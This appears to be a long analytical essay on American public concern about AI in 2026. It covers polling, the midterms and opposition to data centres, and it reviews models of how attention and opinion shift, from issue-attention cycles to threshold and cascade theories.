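Open questions are a harder test of attention, because people must think of AI without a prompt. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem and lets them give more than one answer. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that no more than 1% named "advancement of computers/technology" at any point between March and September 2026. In September, 30% named poor leadership and 13% the cost of living.

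Some people who are thinking of AI may say "jobs" instead, which Gallup counts under unemployment. But that category got only 1% to 3% in those months, so even if all of those answers were about AI, the combined share would have stayed below about 4%. The question can register changes in public concern, since the share naming an economic problem rose from 22% in October 2007 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis.

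AI doesn't rank near the top even when people can name several problems. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a poll of 1,146 adults in December 2025, people could list up to five problems for the government to work on. AI wasn't among the ten most common answers, the last of which was taxes, at 13%. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) asked 2,779 registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. The economy got 29%, and AI got less than the 4% needed to appear on the chart.

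The pattern abroad seems similar. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports the answers to Gallup's open question, asked in 107 countries between March and October 2025. In the median country, 23% named the economy, more than twice the share who named any of the next most common answers, which were work, politics and safety. AI wasn't among the leading answers, though some of the answers about work could reflect worry about AI and jobs.

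### How wording changes the answer

Coverage of the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave conflicting accounts of how much AI mattered to voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) said that a majority of voters had called data centres a top issue. A week later, Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, in which AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

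The difference comes largely from the questions. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Someone who voted mainly over petrol prices could also call data centres a major factor, then name petrol when asked what drove their vote. The polls may also have asked about different subjects, since Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the exit-poll question as covering both AI and data centres.

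The table puts the main 2026 results side by side, with each question in shortened form.

| Question | Survey | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Are you more concerned or more excited? | Pew Research Center, June | 52% more concerned |
| How much did data centres matter to your vote? | NBC exit poll, November | 56% crucial or major |
| What are your top two issues? | The Argument, May–June | 6% |
| What one issue should candidates discuss? (own words) | Pew Research Center, July | under 4% |
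| What should be Congress's top priority? | Navigator Research, May | 1% |
| What is the most important problem? (own words) | Gallup, September | 1% (all technology) |
| What drove your vote? | Cygnal, November | 1% |

Smaller changes in wording also affect poll results. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research asked Americans about the "long-term impact" of AI on society as a whole, and pessimists outnumbered optimists by 39% to 18%, with 29% unsure. When it asked about the "future development" of AI, optimists were slightly ahead, by 44% to 41%.

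Mentioning AI in a survey question may itself raise worry. In March, Blue Rose found that 56% of people were concerned about themselves or a relative losing a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were concerned about a job loss in that period when the question gave no cause. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the first number shouldn't be higher. Asking whether something is "important" can also make people seem more concerned about it than they are. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, but that doesn't mean 43% put AI near the top of their own concerns.

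None of this makes the high numbers false. A concern that people rank low can still decide how they answer or vote when they are asked about it directly. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, though they didn't have to weigh data centres against the price of food. These results come only from places where the issue was prominent enough to reach the ballot, and more than half of the measures were in Ohio.

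### The turn against data centres

Opposition to data centres is the only measure that clearly moved during 2026. Lichtenberg reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all place the shift from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area continued to rise between the two waves of the Annenberg survey, from 49% to 61%, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%.

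The rise in opposition is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 17 points, and the 1,241 people who answered both times changed by about as much as the full samples did. Opposition grew in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. By September, Gallup and YouGov had measured opposition at 71% or more, according to Lichtenberg, and in November it was 76% in the NBC exit poll. The wording varied across these surveys, so they can't be joined into a single curve, but together they look more like a climb over many months than a single jump in March.

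Views of AI didn't change significantly between the same two Annenberg waves. The share who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points.

Local concerns could explain much of the opposition without any new worry about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77% of people were worried about higher electricity rates, and 64% said building data centres rapidly wasn't a good thing. People in Cygnal's focus groups called the buildings "soulless", and some saw no need for more of them because their phones and films already worked. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, thinks that broader anxiety about AI also shaped how people saw the buildings. The Annenberg figures are consistent with his view, since people who had been uneasy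 about AI since 2023 may have found a nearby target for that unease. But the figures are evidence against the idea that new alarm about AI caused the turn against data centres.

### What moved opinion, and what moved only attention

| Date | Event | What the measures did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Concern rises from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to warn about AI | Falls close to the same rise |
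| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | 6.1 million views; concern at 51% that August |
| 2024 to 2026 | Fear of job losses grows | Share expecting fewer jobs rises from 64% to 71% |
| February–March 2026 | Majorities turn against data centres | Opposition keeps rising; concern about AI doesn't |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | Over 100 million views; AI at 1% in Cygnal's November poll |

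ChatGPT is the most plausible cause of the only large jump in concern, but the only evidence is timing. Pew asks its question about once a year, so its figures can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from the effects of the news coverage that followed, the more powerful GPT-4, or the warning from Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI.

The departures in 2024 and 2026 moved attention, but there is little sign that they changed opinion. Pew's figure was no higher after Leike's post than before it. Sharma left Anthropic in the month when opinion on data centres began to turn, but a post with a million views, on a different subject, is unlikely to have changed the minds of a tenth of the country. Coxon's post reached politicians quickly, and within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". It is unknown whether the post worried the public, because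 Pew, Gallup and Bentley hadn't repeated their annual questions by the time of the election. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government in an open letter to support ways of pacing development, and the letter's effect on opinion is unknown for the same reason.

Surveys do measure job fears directly. Gallup found that 27% of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). In Gallup and Bentley's surveys, the share of people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% over the latest year. But in February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% expected fewer jobs, not significantly different from the previous September, so the increase may have come later in 2026.

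The cause of these fears is less clear. According to Pew, the share of Democrats who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share slipped from 70% to 68%. If people were mainly reacting to layoffs, the share should have risen in both parties. Democrats' general concern about AI also stayed at 46% until 2024 and rose only after Donald Trump, who wants the United States to dominate AI, returned to office. This suggests that people's views of AI depend partly on their views of the politicians who promote it. But this inference also relies on timing, and young adults, who lean Democratic, have more reason than most to worry about starting a career, which may explain part of the rise.

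### Is any of this exponential?

The six comparable points in Pew's series rise once and then level off. Responses to Gallup and Bentley's question about harm fell and then rose again. Neither series grew exponentially. Across the three resignation posts, views fell to a sixth from the first to the second, then rose a hundredfold for the third. These changes show how much views vary between posts and can't be used to estimate a growth rate.

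The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good comes closest to exponential growth. It fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose by about a third each year, to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. A straight line from 2024 to 2026 gives 37% for 2025 and an exponential gives 36%, a difference too small for the survey to detect. Growth of a third a year also couldn't continue for long, because the share would pass 100% in 2029.

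Annenberg measured a faster rise in opposition to data centres, but two data points are too few to establish whether the rise was exponential. If opposition kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would exceed 100% in a little over nine months.

AI's salience could be growing exponentially without anyone noticing, because Gallup rounds to whole numbers and marks anything under 0.5% with an asterisk. If the share of Americans who name AI as the top problem started at 0.2% and doubled every six months, the half-yearly figures would be 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.6%, which Gallup's table would show as two asterisks, then 1%, then 2%. From March to September 2026, the actual entries for technology were an asterisk, 1%, three asterisks, 1% and 1%. Either a share that doubles every six months or one that stays at half a percent could produce that record.

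## How does attention to a technology rise and fall?

Public attention rarely grows as steadily as a technology does. Most models of attention predict quiet periods and surges, and some predict that attention will fall while the technology or problem keeps growing. There is good evidence for surges, but much less evidence that they follow a fixed sequence.

### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, tried to explain why Americans had suddenly become alarmed about pollution, when their attitudes had changed much faster than the environment had. He proposed that public interest in a problem passes through five stages:

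1. Conditions are bad and some experts are worried, but few other people have noticed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that a solution is close.
3. People realize that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Drivers want less smog, for example, but they also want to drive.
4. Interest fades. Some people are discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about, and some are bored. Another issue is usually entering its second stage by then.
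5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that began in the second stage usually survive, and average attention stays higher than before the problem's discovery.

In this model, people lose interest in a problem even if nobody has solved it. Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and aren't exciting in themselves. If some people lose their jobs to AI while most people enjoy using chatbots, AI meets the first two conditions. It fits the third less well, because journalists keep getting new models to write about.

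Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, with between 29% and 67% of its changes. This is a weak test, because one of the five decades had to be the highest. They also compared the changes in 12 policy areas with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. In seven areas, the government made the most changes in the decade when public concern was highest, and in four it did so in the following decade. This suggests that governments respond to public attention, but data by decade can't show a surge of interest that lasts two or three years.

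Polling on Downs's own example, the environment, supports only part of his model. *Environment an enduring concern*, a Resources for the Future review of a decade of polls, found that people had largely stopped naming pollution as a problem unprompted, but that support for environmental protection had lasted.

News coverage can also follow this curve because the problem itself grows and then eases. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained*, Ahmed (2026) counted headlines about measles in seven English-language Bangladeshi newspapers. There were only seven such headlines in the three years before 2026, then 32 in March, 160 in April, 172 in May and 32 in June during that year's outbreak. But the archive for June was incomplete, and the outbreak was easing, with average daily cases down from 1,277 in mid-May to 981 in mid-June. Downs's distinctive claim is that attention fades even when conditions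 don't improve, so we can't test it with an outbreak that was already easing.

### Competition for limited attention

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, put more weight on competition. They treat attention as a scarce resource and argue that each public arena, such as a newspaper or a parliament, has a limited carrying capacity. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* gives newspaper column space and television airtime as examples of this limit. A half-hour news programme can add a story about AI only by giving other stories less time. Geels and Penna, in a passage quoted in *Celebrity status*, describe the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems become celebrities, more get some attention because professionals and campaigners keep them alive, and most stay on the margins.

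An issue's share of attention can fall while the issue grows. Suppose editors give each subject space in proportion to its news value. AI has a news value of 1 and everything else adds up to 19, so AI gets 5% of the space. A year later, AI's value has doubled to 2 and the other subjects still add up to 19, but a war with a value of 20 has started. AI now gets 2/41 of the space, or slightly less than 5%.

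Attention in one place, such as the news, can also raise attention in others, which produces surges. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) identified 9,917 public stances that 836 large companies took on nine divisive issues between 2008 and 2025. Companies took more stances on an issue in the month when news coverage or Google searches peaked, and the increase then faded. Corporate statements also make news, so some of the influence may run from companies to the news.

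That study supports the idea of feedback between arenas, but it doesn't test displacement, the model's other main prediction. A good test would check whether coverage of other issues falls when an unrelated event, such as an earthquake, fills the news. Displacement may be weaker online because a website has more room than a newspaper, though readers' time is still limited.

### Agenda-setting by the news media

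When space is limited, editors have a lot of influence over which issues people notice. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) proposed that the news affects what people think about more than what they think. In autumn 1968 they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name what they saw as the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. They compared the answers with coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes that supplied most of the town's political news.

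The correlation between emphasis in major news stories and in voters' answers was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. The answers of voters who leaned towards a candidate also tended to match the news as a whole better than the news about their own side. This suggests they hadn't simply picked out the stories that suited them.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that a correlation doesn't prove influence. Editors might cover what readers already care about, although none of the nine news sources was based in Chapel Hill, where the voters lived. Events could also affect both news coverage and voters' concerns. In 1968, the Vietnam War gave editors and voters a reason to rank foreign policy highly.

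Later studies found weaker but still substantial correlations. McCombs reports that most comparisons give correlations of at least 0.5, and that news magazine coverage during the 1960s correlated at 0.78 with answers to Gallup's open question. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation in how the public ranks issues, and 0.78 accounts for about 60%.

Agenda-setting implies that public attention to AI depends on which stories editors choose. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of six risk categories, societal risks were the most common, existential risks came fifth and environmental risks came last. The study didn't measure what readers thought, so it shows the media's agenda but not its effect. By 2026 most Americans opposed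 new data centres, which shows how quickly a subject low on that list can become prominent.

### Punctuated equilibrium

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a model of how institutions respond to new information. Governments can deal with only a few problems at a time, and rules and vested interests make change difficult. Governments therefore ignore or play down most warnings. When a problem becomes urgent, they concentrate on it and often overreact. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

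Suppose a town's traffic grows by 1,000 cars a year. The council makes only small repairs for nine years, until traffic jams become the main subject of every meeting. In the tenth year it builds a road for 15,000 extra cars. The road budget changes only slightly for nine years and then jumps, even though traffic grew steadily the whole time.

If many small, independent influences determined budgets, yearly changes would follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, in which very large changes almost never happen. Punctuated equilibrium predicts more tiny changes and more huge ones than that. A common way to describe the huge ones is a power law:

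P(change > x) = C·x^(−α)

Here x is the size of the change, C is a constant and α sets how quickly large changes become rare. The table compares the two distributions for α = 2, with both set to give the same chance of a change above 10%.

| Size of yearly change | Chance under a normal distribution | Chance under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| More than 20% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 80 |
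| More than 30% | 1 in 240 million | 1 in 180 |

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found that budget changes in many Western democracies fit a power law rather than a normal distribution. Most changes were small, and a few were very large. The pattern appeared in different types of political system, though its strength varied with each country's institutions.

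The exact shape of the distribution is less certain. A power law gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but other distributions can look nearly straight too. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn that such plots can mislead. Early S-curves pose a similar problem because they look exponential. The difficulty of identifying a power law weakens the claim of a universal law more than it weakens the finding that huge changes are too common for a bell curve.

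Budgets measure government action, and public attention may behave differently. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found more institutional friction at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. An editor can change a front page overnight, without the legislative approval a budget needs. By that logic, attention to AI should change more smoothly than AI law.

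### The hype cycle

The research firm Gartner introduced the hype cycle, a model of expectations about a technology, in 1995 (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025, *Semantic Web And Software Agents*). In this model, a new invention attracts interest, and expectations climb to a peak. They collapse when projects disappoint, recover as people find practical uses, and settle on a plateau. Unlike Downs's cycle, the hype cycle ends with lasting success.

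The hype cycle curve is the sum of a bell-shaped curve for excitement and an S-curve for the technology's maturity. Suppose excitement peaks at 100 in year two, and maturity rises towards 60 and is halfway there in year seven. The total falls from 100 in year two to 8 in year five, then climbs towards 60. If the technology matures four years earlier, the total peaks at 116 and never falls below about 54 afterwards. The slump therefore depends on a long gap between the excitement and the useful product, and a technology that improves fast enough might barely have one.

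Critics object that few technologies go through all the phases in order. Many fail and never recover, and others spread without a slump. People who illustrate the cycle with successful technologies leave out the failures. The phases also have no fixed length, so a believer can always say that a forgotten invention will still recover. Excitement and maturity have no common unit, so it is unclear what their sum measures.

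The history of AI doesn't fit a single cycle either, because AI is a changing collection of techniques, each with its own ups and downs. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point out that neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, went through several cycles before their breakthrough. Software agents were fashionable in the mid-1990s, disappointed investors by 1999 and are fashionable again. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also combined 16 published illustrations of AI's history, which generally show 1995 to 2010 as a slump. None of the 16 includes the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by software agents, although research on it boomed after 2000. Such illustrations show how people remember the past, and they can miss a surge of interest.

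### When attention feeds on itself

Self-exciting models describe how one mention of a subject leads to others. Someone posts about a new chatbot, a friend replies, and a journalist who sees the exchange writes an article. The statistician Alan Hawkes published the basic model in 1971. The expected number of mentions per hour (or per day) at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − t_i)

The term μ is the rate of mentions prompted by outside events, such as a product launch. Each earlier mention, at time t_i, adds φ(t − t_i) to the total rate at time t. This addition usually shrinks as the mention gets older.

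The total area under φ is the branching ratio, n, which is the average number of further mentions that each mention directly triggers. One outside mention triggers n others on average, those trigger n² and so on. If n is below 1, the average total is:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

Over a long period, the average rate of mentions is therefore μ/(1 − n).

| Branching ratio n | Total mentions per outside mention |
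|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Small changes in n matter most when n is close to 1. If n rises from 0.9 to 0.95, each mention triggers only about 6% more replies, but total activity doubles. Surges also last longer as n approaches 1. If φ decays exponentially with a half-life of one day, a surge takes ten days to halve when n is 0.9. At n = 1 or above, the average total is infinite, and mentions can multiply until nearly everyone has joined in.

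The model also produces many small bursts and a few huge ones, even if all outside mentions are equally interesting. At n = 0.9, about 41% of outside mentions trigger no further mentions, while about one in 60 leads to more than 100. Chance could therefore explain part of the hundredfold difference in views between two of the resignation posts.

If μ grows by 10% a month and n stays the same, mentions also grow by 10% a month on average, with bursts. So attention can grow exponentially for a while if the supply of outside news does. But n is hard to measure. A thousand people may post about a product launch because they saw one another's posts or because they all watched the launch, and a model that leaves out the launch will overestimate n.

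ChatGPT's release in November 2022 caused much more discussion than DALL·E, an earlier OpenAI system that makes images. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) uses 3.8 million posts from the two months after ChatGPT's release and treats the release as a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that draws public attention to a subject. The paper suggests three reasons for the difference: more jobs involve writing than making pictures, AI text is often harder to recognize than AI images, and Microsoft's backing brought extra publicity. In the self-exciting model, the first two would probably raise n and the third would raise μ.

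The discussion grew more critical over those two months mainly because sceptics joined late, while most early enthusiasts hadn't changed their minds. A fall in average sentiment can therefore look like the disappointment described in Downs's cycle or the hype cycle even when no individual has become disappointed.

### Do AI patents predict AI searches?

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, tried to connect innovation and attention directly. They measured innovation by monthly US patent publications in eight areas of AI from January 2014 to December 2023, and attention by an index of US Google searches for 20 terms, including "machine learning", "deepfake" and "ChatGPT". The self-exciting part of their model describes the patents, and a separate part describes monthly changes in searches. They built the model on data through 2022 and tested its forecasts for 2023.

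In the version Rafe and Das selected, AI patents influence later searches but searches don't influence patents. This result is partly due to their settings. They had switched off the links from searches to patents and allowed at most four of the eight possible links from patents to searches, and the model used all four. When they switched on the links from searches to patents in a separate run, forecasts of patents got worse, which is some evidence against influence in that direction. But search forecasts were just as accurate without the links from patents to searches.

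| Forecast for 2023 | Selected model's error | Comparison model | Comparison model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 471 | Self-exciting model without searches | 532 |
| Searches | 0.295 | Simpler model with past patents | 0.295 |
| Searches | 0.295 | Last month's searches alone | 0.320 |

The selected model's forecasts were at least as good as those of the others, but chance could explain both of its leads in the table. Patent data added little to the search forecasts, and the previous month's searches for AI were nearly enough to make them. Removing the patent data raised the error from 0.295 to 0.316, a difference that chance could also explain.

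The check on whether searches measure public attention was weak. Rafe and Das compared their index with the share of people who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, and found a correlation of 0.57, but they had only three survey points. Three points from two unrelated series would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

The study also found no clear break when ChatGPT appeared. Rafe and Das tested each month of 2022 as a possible turning point, and November, when ChatGPT was released, ranked 11th out of 12. February ranked first, though none of the AI milestones they were studying happened that month. But their main index reflects broad interest in AI, and the surge in searches about generative AI shows up mostly in a second index that they didn't use. Patent data also lag, since the patent office usually publishes applications about 18 months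 after filing. The test could therefore easily have missed a sudden jump in attention to chatbots.

### Does steady growth in a technology produce steady growth in attention?

| Model | Attention to a steadily growing technology | What could cause a surge |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Jumps, then fades even if problems remain | A dramatic event |
| Limited attention | Grows only if the technology gains on rival issues | A rival issue fades, or several arenas react together |
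| Agenda-setting | Follows news coverage | Editors give the subject more space |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Stays low for years, then jumps | Ignored warnings become urgent |
| Hype cycle | Peaks early, slumps, then recovers | Early success raises expectations |
| Self-exciting model | Grows steadily on average if outside news does and n is constant | A lucky chain of mentions, or a rise in n |

Only the self-exciting model predicts steady growth in attention, and only under conditions that may not hold.

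The polls on AI fit more than one model. Concern jumped in 2023 and has since plateaued, which doesn't fit a simple link between progress and concern. But most of the models are about attention, and concern can last after attention fades. Few people name AI as the top problem, and most answers are about the economy and politics, which fits the idea that attention is limited. The low share would also fit Downs's first stage, or the quiet period before a jump.

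The link between AI growth and public attention also depends on what people react to. If they notice how much better AI is than it was a year ago, their attention may stay flat, because exponential growth means the same percentage improvement every year. If they react to the number of people they know whose work has changed, attention should rise with adoption and level off when adoption does. Ten small updates may also attract less attention than one big launch, even if they add up to the same progress.

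## How could concern change abruptly?

Concern can change abruptly if people's willingness to act or speak depends on how many others already do. A small cause can then set off a cascade, a chain in which each person's change triggers the next. The conditions for a cascade are hard to see beforehand. Cascades are a better explanation for sudden changes in what people say and do than for changes in what they privately feel. Most opinion that pollsters measure changes slowly.

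### Thresholds

A person's threshold is the share of others who must act or speak before that person does. Someone with a threshold of zero acts even if no one else has, while someone with a threshold of 30% waits until 30% of the group has acted. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses the example of 100 people in a square who might riot.

One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That makes one rioter, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

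Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters, so nobody joins. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to one.

The two crowds differ in only one of their 100 people, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Two almost identical publics can therefore behave very differently, and a crowd's behaviour is poor evidence of what its members want.

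The same calculation works for any mix of thresholds:

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of people acting in round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r.

Evenly spaced thresholds are unusual, so Granovetter also modeled thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. If the standard deviation, a measure of their spread, is below about 12.2 percentage points, at most about 6% of people act. Just above that value, nearly everyone does. The table shows the share acting in two such groups.

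| Round | Standard deviation of 12 points | Standard deviation of 12.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 5% |
| 10 | 4% | 8% |
| 15 | 4% | 14% |
| 17 | 4% | 31% |
| 18 | 4% | 68% |
| 19 | 4% | 100% |

In the second group, participation rises slowly for 15 rounds and then jumps from 14% to 100% in four rounds. A poll couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart in advance. Even if 1,000 people could state their thresholds exactly, the margin of error on the standard deviation would be about half a point, which is as large as the difference between the groups.

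Friendships can also affect whether people join. Suppose 48 of 100 people have acted and a woman with a threshold of 50% has not. If 15 of her 20 friends have acted, and she counts each friend twice, she in effect sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. When Granovetter added friendships to the first crowd in simulations, the most common result was a single rioter. Adding them to the second crowd rarely produced more than five or ten. The first crowd's riot of 100 was therefore much more fragile than the second crowd's riot of one, which suggests that complete cascades need unusually favourable conditions.

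If thresholds were holding people back, many would say beforehand that they would sign, march or complain if others did. Participation would also vary widely between similar towns. But the threshold model describes actions that other people can see. A person can worry without knowing whether anyone else does, so thresholds apply more directly to protest than to concern.

### Views that people hide

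One reason to wait for others is that speaking first can be costly. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses the term preference falsification for expressing a view in public that differs from one's private view. The private view is the one a person would express in a secret ballot. In Kuran's model, people choose what to say by adding up two benefits:

value of a public position = reputation + integrity

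Reputation covers the rewards and punishments from other people, and it improves as more people take the same position. Integrity is the satisfaction of saying what one really thinks.

Suppose a hospital's nurses all privately think a new shift system is dangerous. The reputational value of a position is 10 times the share of nurses who take it publicly, and one nurse values honesty at 4. If a share S of the nurses are already speaking out, she gets 10S + 4 from joining them and 10(1 − S) from defending the system, so she speaks out once S passes 30%. A colleague who values honesty at 8 speaks out once S passes 10%. Nobody goes first unless they value honesty at more than 10, so the whole staff could oppose the system while appearing to support it.

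Kuran also measures how close a society is to a sudden shift. If nobody is speaking out yet, the measure is:

potential = share who would end up speaking out − share needed to start the shift

The table gives four of Kuran's theoretical examples, in which influential people count for more.

| Share needed to start a shift | Share speaking out afterwards | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| No shift possible | 0% | 0 |
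| 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.8 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.85 |

All four societies look equally calm because public opposition starts at zero in each, even in the last one, where a fifth of the people privately want complete change.

In this model, growing private discontent can prepare a shift but can't start one by itself. Making it easier to speak out can do both. News that many others agree can start a shift, but only if circumstances already favor one. A minor event that reveals hidden agreement can therefore matter more than years of worsening conditions.

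This makes sudden change hard to predict, even for those who want it. Early in 1917, weeks before the Russian monarchy fell, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself wouldn't live to see the revolution. After a revolution, people talk freely about grievances they had kept quiet, and some exaggerate how early they changed sides. Historians then have plenty of evidence that the change was coming, although hardly anyone could have seen it at the time.

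The theory is also easy to apply too widely. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, links it to events as different as the French Revolution and the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. People can attribute almost any surprise to hidden views afterwards, and calm is as consistent with hidden anger as with contentment. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, a 2019 paper that tests Kuran's theory in computer simulations, treats such cascades as possible but rare.

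Researchers can test the theory if they measure the gap between private and public views before concern changes abruptly. One method is a list experiment. Half the respondents get four harmless statements, the other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement. If only 15% admit to it when asked directly, about 25% are hiding their view. If the two methods give the same answer, there is little hidden opinion for a cascade to reveal.

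### Repeated warnings

Cascades can also change what people believe. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this habit can create a feedback loop. The more people talk about a risk, the more easily it comes to mind and the more likely it seems, so even more people talk about it.

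An availability cascade keeps going for two reasons. Some people know little about the risk and reasonably assume that others know more. Others doubt the warning but repeat it or stay silent because they don't want to seem stupid or callous. As sceptics go quiet, undecided people hear fewer reasons for doubt.

Suppose a parent thinks there is a 5% chance that the paint on a school's climbing frame is toxic, and that each independent report of a problem doubles the odds. After five independent reports, the parent should put the chance at about 63%. But if one parent had evidence and the other four repeated it, there is only one independent report, and the chance should be about 10%. A parent who doesn't know that the other four were repeating the first will be far too worried.

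One person can have a similar effect by repeating a claim. Kuran and Sunstein cite psychology experiments in which people rated statements as more valid simply because they had heard them before. Campaigners can use this effect deliberately, although many sincerely believe the warnings they repeat.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump. They argue that public alarm there went far beyond the proven danger. They also think that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and can make people too relaxed about a serious risk. But they chose cases in which alarm did spread, so their examples can't show how often repeated warnings fail.

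Several things can stop a cascade. People trust different sources, so alarm may spread quickly through one group without having much effect on another. Warnings also have less effect when people can easily see what they would have to give up to heed them. Reports about the dangers of driving, for example, haven't persuaded many people to give up their cars. And beliefs that rest on little evidence can collapse as quickly as they formed, so a sudden rise in concern need not last.

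Before an availability cascade, most people would have little reliable information of their own, and many of the warnings would trace back to a few sources. People's estimates of the risk would then rise as they heard more warnings, even without new evidence. The first two conditions are too common to help predict which risk will cause the next scare. The third is a better indicator, but by the time it appears, the cascade may already be under way.

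### Committed minorities

In the models so far, people join once enough others have. A related theory concerns how large a minority must be to change everyone else's behaviour if its members never give way. Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30.

In each round, two players saw a picture of the same face and typed a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Afterwards they saw only their partner's answer, then moved on to new partners. They didn't know how many people were playing. Every group soon settled on one name.

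The researchers' confederates, whom the other players couldn't identify, then all started using a different name and stuck to it. In five groups they made up less than 25% of the players, and in the other five between 25% and 31%. All five smaller minorities failed, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with larger minorities, most or all of the other players adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

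A simple model explains the tipping point. Each player uses whichever name was most common in their last 12 interactions. If committed players make up 20% of the group, there is about a 0.4% chance that at least seven of a player's 12 partners will use the new name, which is enough to make that player switch. At 25%, the chance is about 1.4%. Players who switch then expose others to the new name, but it keeps spreading only above the tipping point, where they convert enough others before switching back.

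In large simulated groups, the tipping point was 24.2%, but it depended heavily on the assumptions. Centola and colleagues found that it was just over 10% if players remembered only four interactions and about 40% if they remembered 100. If players liked the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% could succeed.

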